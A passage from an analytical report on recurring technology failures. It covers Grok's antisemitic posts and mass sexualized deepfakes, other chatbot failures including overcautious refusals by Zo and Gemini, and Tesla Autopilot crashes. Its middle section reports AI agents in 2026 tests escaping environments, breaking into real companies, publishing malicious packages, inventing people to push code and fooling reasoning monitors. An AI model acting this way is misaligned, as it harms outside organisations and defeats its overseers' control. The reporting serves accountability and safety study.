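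The remedies from May did little to prevent this. The line about politically incorrect claims was public before the posts began, but publishing a prompt does not oblige anyone to change it, and may not reveal instructions that other code adds later. The promised checks were meant to stop unauthorised changes, and xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. The monitoring team should have helped most, but the update went live late in the evening, xAI says it noticed the bad replies in the morning, and Grok kept posting until the afternoon.

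xAI also says that it tests Grok before every release, including with a range of user personalities. Either this update escaped the tests or the tests did not include enough hostile threads. Afterwards xAI reran the conversations that had gone wrong, and said it had added more monitoring and more checks before release. The July posts therefore had a different cause from the May remark about the Holocaust but did a similar kind of harm, and thorough testing of the whole system might have caught both.

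A third case followed within days, when users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname. It searched the web, found a meme about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler", according to xAI's explanation in Willison. Deleting the old instructions could not have prevented this, because the answer came from publicity about the first failure. xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis.

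After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed an instruction permitting politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt, but The Decoder found that Grok 4's prompt still had it. xAI did not list that instruction among the three it blamed for the posts, so it may have done no harm. Still, a company that removes an instruction as a precaution should check for it in its next model.

### Sexualized images of real people

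The most harmful failure came at the end of 2025. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) describes how it developed. From about April 2025, people could ask Grok to edit pictures in public threads on X. The news site 404 Media reported in May that some were using it to undress women in photographs. In July, xAI introduced an image model that preserved people's faces better. On December 23 and 24, it released a button for editing pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

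Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in real photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total of about three million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children.

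X and xAI told the commissioner that hostile users had got around the safeguards by using innocent words such as "paint" and "floss". This is hard to prevent, but the companies had reason to expect it. In its own privacy assessment, xAI had considered that people might use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation, and had rated the occasional sexualized deepfake as a low risk. xAI did not assess Grok's public account separately because it saw the account as another way to reach the same service. The commissioner disagreed because Grok posts those images where anyone in the thread can see them. The commissioner also found that the companies could probably have prevented the harm by building strong safeguards before launch.

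The companies say they became aware of the problem on December 28 and began searching for offending images that day. xAI introduced the first new technical limits on January 8, when it stopped the public account from answering such requests and restricted its image generation to paying subscribers. In July xAI had shut down Grok's replies after 16 hours, but this time it left the image tool running for 11 days before restricting it. The commissioner later recommended suspending the tool until xAI could show that its safeguards worked, and the companies replied that this was not warranted.

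On January 14, xAI extended the limits to the other versions of Grok. According to DW, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they are illegal. The research group AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in more than half of a sample of Grok's images from late December, but in about 10% by January 13 and 14. The second set of limits was too recent to explain much of that drop, so either the first set worked or users were losing interest. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* also reports that the public account was no longer producing as many sexualized images.

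Grok's restrictions worked much less well away from its public account. On the morning of January 15, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot with photos of themselves. In the first round, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had told it that the images would be used to humiliate the person. The test was small and the reporters chose the prompts, but an 82% compliance rate is far too high to be explained by a few clever prompts. As with the Windows flaw that Stone described, the fix blocked the most visible route but left another one open.

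X said in March 2026 that violations had fallen by about half. The commissioner objected that X had not given a baseline and that xAI had offered no figures for Grok's separate app. In June, Grok's site still hosted sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Those images may have been old, which would show a failure to remove them rather than new failures. The companies have agreed to give the commissioner an annual independent audit with statistics on how well the safeguards work, which may provide better figures.

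The companies also argue that users bear primary responsibility for what they make with Grok. In July 2026, xAI sued a man who had used it to generate sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Suing may deter some users, but it does not explain why the tool complied. The commissioner rejected the companies' argument because they built the tool, host it and offer it commercially.

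Courts may still determine how much xAI knew. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies. Their central claim is that Grok's "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). New Mexico sued on similar grounds and alleges that xAI ignored warnings from its own staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If the claim about spicy mode is true, some of the harm resulted from a product decision, and better filters would have fixed only part of the problem. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it never intended to produce sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had reached no finding by October 14, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

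### Microsoft, Meta and Google

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people it talked to. Users taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate such attacks, but accidentally switched it on again a week later. Its next chatbot, Zo, avoided religion and politics so strictly that it cut off a user who mentioned being bullied for being Muslim, as Quartz reported in 2018. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and limited them to five exchanges before gradually relaxing the limit. Bing did not learn from users' messages as Tay had, so the obvious remedy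 for Tay, preventing it from learning that way, would not have helped.

Meta's BlenderBot 3 repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories within days of its launch in August 2022. Meta kept the demo online and said users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate. In November, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, which produced convincing articles with false claims and invented references. Meta withdrew the public version after three days. Offensive remarks and fake science are different harms, but both models produced plausible text without checking it. In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. In August, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta said it had removed them. The guidelines may have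 been a cause of the behavior reported in April rather than a new failure.

Google's first public failure of this kind came in February 2023, when its chatbot Bard, in an advertisement, wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, and Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing. In May 2024, its AI Overviews, which summarise search results, advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Google explained that the system had relied on satire and forum jokes, especially for odd questions that few serious pages answer, and limited the use of both. A remedy for factual errors like Bard's would not necessarily have fixed AI Overviews, which often repeated bad pages accurately. But testing it with strange questions before launch might have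 revealed the problem.

### When a remedy goes too far

Google's Gemini is the clearest case of overcorrection. In February 2024, it generated images of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people, to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also begun refusing some harmless requests. Google stopped it from generating images of people and began restoring the feature about six months later.

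Something similar may have happened with Grok's political answers. In June 2025, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, and the instruction to make politically incorrect claims followed in July. According to The Decoder, *The New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from different dates, and concluded that xAI had pushed its answers to the right. This method separates the effect of the prompt from that of other changes.

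After the antisemitic posts, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both extremes. xAI's change counts as an overcorrection only if the June answer was a failure. If that answer was accurate, xAI was replacing a good answer with a worse one. The Gemini case is clearer, because almost everyone could agree that stereotyped images were a real problem and that the remedy had gone too far.

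### Sorting the cases

| Later failure | Earlier failure | Pattern | Could the earlier remedy have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Grok's altered prompt, February 2025 | Same cause | No, xAI had only reversed the change |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Grok on the Holocaust, May 2025 | Different cause, similar harm | Monitoring could have shortened it |
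| Grok 4's surname, July 2025 | Grok's antisemitic posts | Different cause, similar harm | No |
| Grok's shift to the right, July 2025 | Answers that Musk disliked | Overcorrection, if those answers were wrong | Musk's remedy produced it |
| Grok's sexualized images, December 2025 | Undressed photos, May 2025 | Probably the same cause, on a larger scale | Stronger image safeguards could have |
| Grok's private images, January 2026 | Grok's public images | Same cause | Only partly, as a route stayed open |
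| Zo's refusals | Tay | Overcorrection | Microsoft's caution produced them |
| Bing, 2023 | Tay | Different cause, loosely similar harm | No |
| Galactica, 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Broadly similar cause, different harm | No |
| Meta's chatbots and minors, 2025 | BlenderBot 3 and Galactica | Unrelated | No |
| Gemini's images, 2024 | Stereotypes in earlier image generators | Overcorrection | Google's remedy produced it |
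| AI Overviews, 2024 | Bard | Different cause, similar harm | Perhaps, with broader testing |

All three rows in which the same cause returned, or probably did, are about xAI. The two image cases from 2025 and 2026 are the most serious, because the company had considered the risk, the commissioner found that stronger safeguards were available, and xAI chose to keep the tool running. But the comparison with other companies is a little unfair to xAI. Grok's failures happened within a year of one another, while Microsoft released Bing's chatbot seven years after Tay, using completely different technology. xAI also published its prompts and named the exact lines behind the July posts. Other companies give vaguer explanations, which makes it harder to show that a cause has returned.

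### Why the cases do not support a ranking

Companies can fairly point out that they serve very large numbers of people. X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada alone in April 2025. Google said in 2024 that AI Overviews had broken its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries. That rate isn't comparable with Meta's 0.11% for BlenderBot 3, because Meta counted replies that users disliked enough to report, while Google counted policy violations, which may not include a silly answer about pizza.

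They can also point to quick corrections. xAI reversed the February change immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after completing the release. Quick corrections limit the damage, but they provide little evidence about whether the next failure will be different.

Even if two companies' chatbots were used equally, a few cases per company would be too few to compare them. Suppose one company has four famous failures and another has two. The rate ratio is 2, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 11, so the company with more failures could still be the safer one. Famous cases are also not a random sample of failures, and a list of embarrassing chatbot remarks leaves out other kinds of failure, such as agents that enter outside systems.

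Some companies' chatbot failures are also easier to detect than others'. Anyone on X can see what Grok's account posts in a public thread, while most chatbots answer in private, where a similar reply might reach only one person. Grok's failures are therefore more likely to become known. They are also more likely to do harm, because a sexualized image in a public thread reaches other people immediately.

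## Did AI agents keep reaching real systems after the first disclosures of 2026?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By October, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AISI had reported that models under test had acted on real outside systems. Most of the events with a known date happened before OpenAI's disclosure, although the order of publication makes it look as if the industry ignored a clear warning.

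### When it happened and when it came out

Anthropic found its first cases after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and stopped running them the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth incident in records the first search had missed, and it disclosed that incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

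Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

| Case | When it happened | When it was disclosed | After OpenAI's disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | September 9 | No |
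| Three Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April, and by July 23 at the latest | July 30 | No, or by two days at most |
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | Before July 21 | July 21 | First disclosure |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July 18 | October 9 | No |
| Agents in an AISI test target real people and organisations | July 25 to 28 | August 4 | Yes |
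| A Meta model enters a company's systems | Unclear | August | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | Unclear | September | Unclear |
| Claude takes other unintended actions on real websites | Unclear | October 9 | Unclear |

OpenAI published its warning on July 21, so Anthropic could not have used it to prevent its incidents in January and April. A later incident shows a failure to learn from the warning only if the company involved had time to respond. Sorting the cases by disclosure date hides this timing and makes the January incident look like the newest of Anthropic's four break-ins, when it was probably the oldest.

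The later disclosures are partly a sign that the warning worked. Anthropic heard about another company's failure, searched its own records and found similar failures that nobody had noticed. When it disclosed the incidents in July, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither of those two had detected the intrusion. Without the search, these cases might never have become public.

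The false tip to Philadelphia police also came too early to count as a recurrence. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude was supposed to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a false tip through its form. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay of almost 12 weeks unacceptable. Their complaint about slow detection and reporting is fair regardless of what OpenAI had disclosed by then.

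The count could also reasonably start before July 21. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in the documents it publishes with new models. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had searched for users' credentials without permission. If the question is whether Anthropic learned from its models' reckless behaviour, the count could start with those documents, and some of the break-ins would probably be recurrences.

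### Four days after the warning

AISI's case is the only one in the table that clearly happened after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of seven models that had to break into simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

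Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent and the gap between the two models is less certain than it looks.

It would be harsh to call this a failure to learn from OpenAI, because AISI had only four days and OpenAI's warning was about models escaping from a sealed environment, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to download tools. AISI's criticism of itself, which would be fair even if OpenAI had disclosed nothing, is that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment as models became more capable.

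By July 24, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The activity in AISI's test of the same model began the next day. Anthropic notified its evaluation partner and the affected organisations on July 27. Neither Anthropic's July account nor AISI's report mentions any warning to AISI during that period. An early message to everyone testing Mythos 5 would have been an easy way to share what Anthropic had learned, though it might have come too late to change a test that was about to start.

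### Environments with an open connection

The incidents in the table have different causes. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner, Irregular. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Because these incidents share one fault, they are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than four independent ones would be. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment, while AISI's environment was open on purpose.

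The strict test counts two incidents as the same failure if one concrete measure would have prevented both. Blocking internet access would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins and AISI's case, but not OpenAI's. A monitor that could stop a run as soon as it reached an outside system might have prevented them all. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic through general monitoring, but only after agents had been acting on the internet for up to three days. Anthropic learned of its cases weeks or months later.

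Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, sets out new requirements for outside organisations that test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. They must now cut off the internet by default, check the connection before every evaluation, and monitor runs as they happen. They must also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is blocked. AISI found that some of its own prompts had wrongly led agents to think there was no legitimate solution, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

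Another rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." If the second statement is false, it gives the model a reason to treat any real website it finds as part of the simulation.

These rules were for cybersecurity tests, but a report in October showed that the problem was wider. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw or worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company still suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. IANS's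 *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) says the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

The suspension is a blunt remedy, but it should prevent another false tip like the one in Philadelphia. That test gave Claude access to live web pages on purpose, so checking for misconfigured connections would not have prevented the tip. The suspension does not stop Claude from making similar mistakes when Anthropic's staff use it for other work. It also makes tests less realistic, and a model that never uses real websites in testing may behave differently once it has access to them.

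### Models that discounted the evidence

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Claude's reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation, and Anthropic took this as a sign of what the model believed. Six weeks later, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own words. Anthropic now faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning they interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and for recklessness, meaning they keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

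The most serious case involved Mythos 5. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then reasoned that the internet around it was fake, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

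The model could have made an honest mistake in such a confusing test, so the researchers checked how the evidence affected its behaviour. They showed individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. They also replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake.

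Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model went ahead significantly less often when it was given added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear instructions about which systems are off limits might therefore have prevented this case, but they would be less reliable for Mythos 5.

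The third model, an internal research model, eventually identified its target as real and stopped. In July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when the researchers reran the model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. The original outcome may have been luck, so it is weak evidence of how the model would usually behave.

Sealing a test environment prevents harm to outsiders, but fixing these faults in the model requires better training. A badly designed task in reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating. As an experiment, Anthropic trained one model on 80 environments with such flaws. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did not behave as badly. Anthropic is therefore removing flawed tasks and adding training meant to improve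 the model's conduct. It could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so it can't be sure that these changes address the right problem.

Newer models show signs of improvement. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, but the test can't show how often they would wrongly make the same judgment on the real internet.

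Biased reasoning can also undermine monitoring. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Its new monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that checks which systems a model contacts, instead of relying on the model's explanation, should be harder to mislead.

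### A release that testing stopped

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The second problem resembles the behaviour in the test incidents.

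The decision is some evidence that OpenAI learned from its own history. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, the company promised to block releases over behaviour problems, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, accepting a delay. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to judge whether OpenAI fixed the problem or only got a better score.

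The 2026 break-ins happened during testing, often with models that were not yet on sale and with safeguards switched off. Very strict release standards can protect the public by stopping the release of a bad model, but a developer could still cause such an incident while checking whether a model met those standards.

### What would show that the remedies worked?

An outside investigator could establish many of the missing dates and causes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the company's four break-ins, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the break-ins. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide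 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act may not apply to the stage at which these failures happened.

Future disclosures will be useful only if they say when the event happened as well as when it was discovered. Another break-in from the spring of 2026 would show that the earlier searches were incomplete, but not that the remedies failed. A cybersecurity test in November with an unnoticed open connection would be strong evidence that Anthropic's August rules had failed or that a tester had not followed them.

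A period without incidents would mean little unless developers also published how many runs they had checked. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006. At that rate, a search of about 70,000 runs would still have a 5% chance of finding none. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so it is safer to count three separate incidents, which raises the number of runs needed for the same 5% chance to about 141,000. Those runs would also have to involve similar tasks and similarly capable models.

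Even a very long clean record in sealed environments would provide almost no evidence about the models, because they would have had no real systems to attack. There would be better evidence that training had worked if a model unexpectedly reached the internet, recognised it, stopped and alerted someone, and did the same when researchers reran the case many times. If a model explained away clear signs that a system was real, that would count against the training, even if a monitor blocked the attack and nobody was harmed.

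## Why did Teslas on Autopilot keep hitting stopped emergency vehicles?

On January 22, 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following a large vehicle in the carpool lane of a freeway in Culver City, California. A fire truck was stopped across the lane ahead with its emergency lights flashing. The large vehicle changed lanes around it, but the Tesla sped up and hit the fire truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. By June 2022, NHTSA had identified 16 crashes, starting with this one, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles.

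Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows to keep its distance from the vehicle in front, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Drivers must watch the road the whole time and take over when necessary. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5.

### Why the car did not brake

NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reconstructs the Culver City crash. The driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph, but traffic was keeping the car at about 21 mph. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front moved away, and Autopilot, with nothing to follow, accelerated toward 80. It detected a stationary object only half a second before impact. The car's automatic emergency braking, which required both radar and camera to identify the same hazard, never activated.

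Other carmakers had the same problem. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it can confuse a stopped car with a sign or a bridge support. A car that braked for every stationary object its radar detected would often brake for nothing, which is dangerous in fast traffic. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

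Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph and when the vehicle in front had just moved out of the way. So engineers in 2018 could not have prevented all these crashes with better detection. US regulators expect the technology to improve, and a rule they issued in 2024 requires most new cars to be able to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph by September 2029.

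### Why the drivers did not brake

The Culver City driver had a coffee and a bagel and told investigators he never saw the fire truck. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the journey and detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. It warned him several times, but not in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds, when it detected no hands. At speeds below 25 mph, that version of the software waited ten minutes before warning the driver.

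NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says decades of research in many industries have shown that people are poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. Some of Tesla's design choices probably made this worse. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) notes that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and then switched Autosteer off. Competing systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

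Tesla checked attention mainly by measuring force on the steering wheel, but drivers can hold the wheel without looking at the road. This check worked badly in the 16 crashes covered by NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Where there was video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the cars. All 11 had detected hands on the wheel, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. In nine of the cars, the driver received no warning to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, if at all. Most of these drivers were therefore doing what the car required, even though they weren't doing what the manual required.

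### Two crashes into crossing trucks

An earlier series of crashes had shown that drivers relied on Autopilot too much. On May 7, 2016, a Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that both drivers had enough time to prevent the crash. It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods.

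Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing trucks, and no carmaker's 2016 models could brake for crossing traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018).

On March 1, 2019, a Model 3 traveling at 69 mph on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. Neither the driver nor the car braked, the trailer sheared off the roof, and the driver died (Insurance Journal, *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board*, 2020). *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019) reports that the driver had apparently not been steering for the last eight seconds before the crash. NHTSA describes a third fatal crash of this kind, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023.

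These crashes count as the same failure by almost any rule, since the system, the danger and the harm all match. Detecting a crossing truck may have been too hard in 2019, but Tesla could more simply have prevented Autosteer from working on roads with crossing traffic. Its manual said the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. The software on the Culver City car already used road type in timing its warnings, so such a restriction was probably feasible before Delray Beach.

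### What the safety board asked for

The NTSB had recommended that restriction in September 2017. It asked six makers of partly automated cars (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find a better way to tell whether the driver is paying attention.

Only the second recommendation could have helped prevent the crashes into emergency vehicles. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways, where Autopilot was supposed to work. Limiting Autopilot to certain types of road might have saved the drivers in Florida, but it would not have prevented the crash into the fire truck in Culver City.

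By August 2019, the other five companies had explained to the NTSB how they monitored drivers and what they were doing to reduce misuse. The board graded their responses to the second recommendation as acceptable, though it kept the recommendation open, and graded Tesla "Await Response". In October 2021, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had still not responded after four years (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

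The board based each grade on what the company reported, so an acceptable grade doesn't prove that the company's cars were safe. But NHTSA later compared Autopilot with competing systems and reached a similar view of Tesla. It called the company an "industry outlier" for combining a capable system with weak checks on the driver.

As in aviation, the NTSB has no regulatory authority, so it cannot enforce its recommendations. This lets it criticise regulators without judging its own rules. According to IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*, it partly blamed the Delray Beach crash on NHTSA, which had not made carmakers restrict where their systems work. NHTSA can investigate defects and press for a recall, but as long as it did not act, Tesla could ignore the NTSB's recommendations.

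### From investigation to recall

NHTSA opened its investigation of the emergency-vehicle crashes on August 13, 2021, and widened it in June 2022 to examine whether Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to stop supervising it. Before closing the case in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes of all kinds and set aside 489, for instance because another driver was at fault or there was too little information. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three types. The last column of the table comes from NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, and covers cars that already had the recall remedy.

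| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | After the remedy, by spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 9 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 6 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 251 | 216 | 20 |

The 211 frontal crashes before the remedy include all 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. They also include crashes into crossing trucks and a pedestrian leaving a school bus, so not all 211 involved emergency vehicles. In more than half of the frontal crashes with suitable data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak controls had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes."

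Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, covering about two million cars. The software update checked drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights and signs away from highways. It also made warnings larger on some models and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. A further change, which owners of existing cars had to turn on themselves, would make it clearer to drivers that they had cancelled Autosteer. The recall partly met the NTSB's second recommendation but not the first, because drivers could still use Autopilot away from highways.

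On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites the 20 crashes in the table and disappointing early tests. When testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the remedy. The same may be true of older cars that have no such camera.

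The 20 crashes do not show that the remedy failed. In the year before September 2023, NHTSA counted about 17 crashes of these three types a month. In the four and a half months after the recall, it counted fewer than five a month in cars with the remedy. The drop might mean that the remedy prevented most crashes, or that the early count was incomplete and many cars had not installed the software yet. By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so later crashes would be a much better test.

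### Would a better check on drivers have been enough?

Ford's experience suggests that better monitoring has limits too. Its BlueCruise system uses a camera to follow the driver's eyes, which should be a better measure of attention than force on the wheel. In February and March 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people.

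The San Antonio driver kept looking at the navigation screen. Ford's system warned drivers who looked away for five seconds, but even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. In the five seconds before the crash, the driver looked ahead for a total of about one second. The Philadelphia driver was under the influence of alcohol and was probably using a phone. The system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

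These crashes make it harder to argue that Tesla could have prevented all of its crashes into emergency vehicles by copying other carmakers. But they don't excuse Tesla's much weaker check on whether drivers were paying attention. Ford's system detected that the San Antonio driver was distracted and warned him twice in the last 30 seconds before the crash. Most of the Tesla drivers who hit emergency vehicles got no warning to pay attention during the last few minutes.

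The NTSB did not address its 2017 recommendations to Ford, but Ford had years of publicity about Tesla to learn from. The Ford crashes also count as recurrences if the question is whether the car industry as a whole learned.

### Tesla's case

Tesla's main defence is that Autopilot makes driving safer overall. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), the company said that owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot and that its quarterly data showed they were safer than drivers without it. Tesla also said that the car repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility and stops them from using Autopilot if they ignore the warnings.

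Tesla also kept changing the system. By August 2019, it had shortened the wait for a warning at low speeds from ten minutes to two. In September 2021, a month after NHTSA opened its investigation, Tesla sent cars an update to help them detect emergency lights in the dark. NHTSA then asked why Tesla had not issued a recall for the update (Morris, 2021, *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall*). A Tesla hit another emergency or maintenance vehicle in Desert Center, California, in January 2022, although NHTSA's file does not show whether that car had the update.

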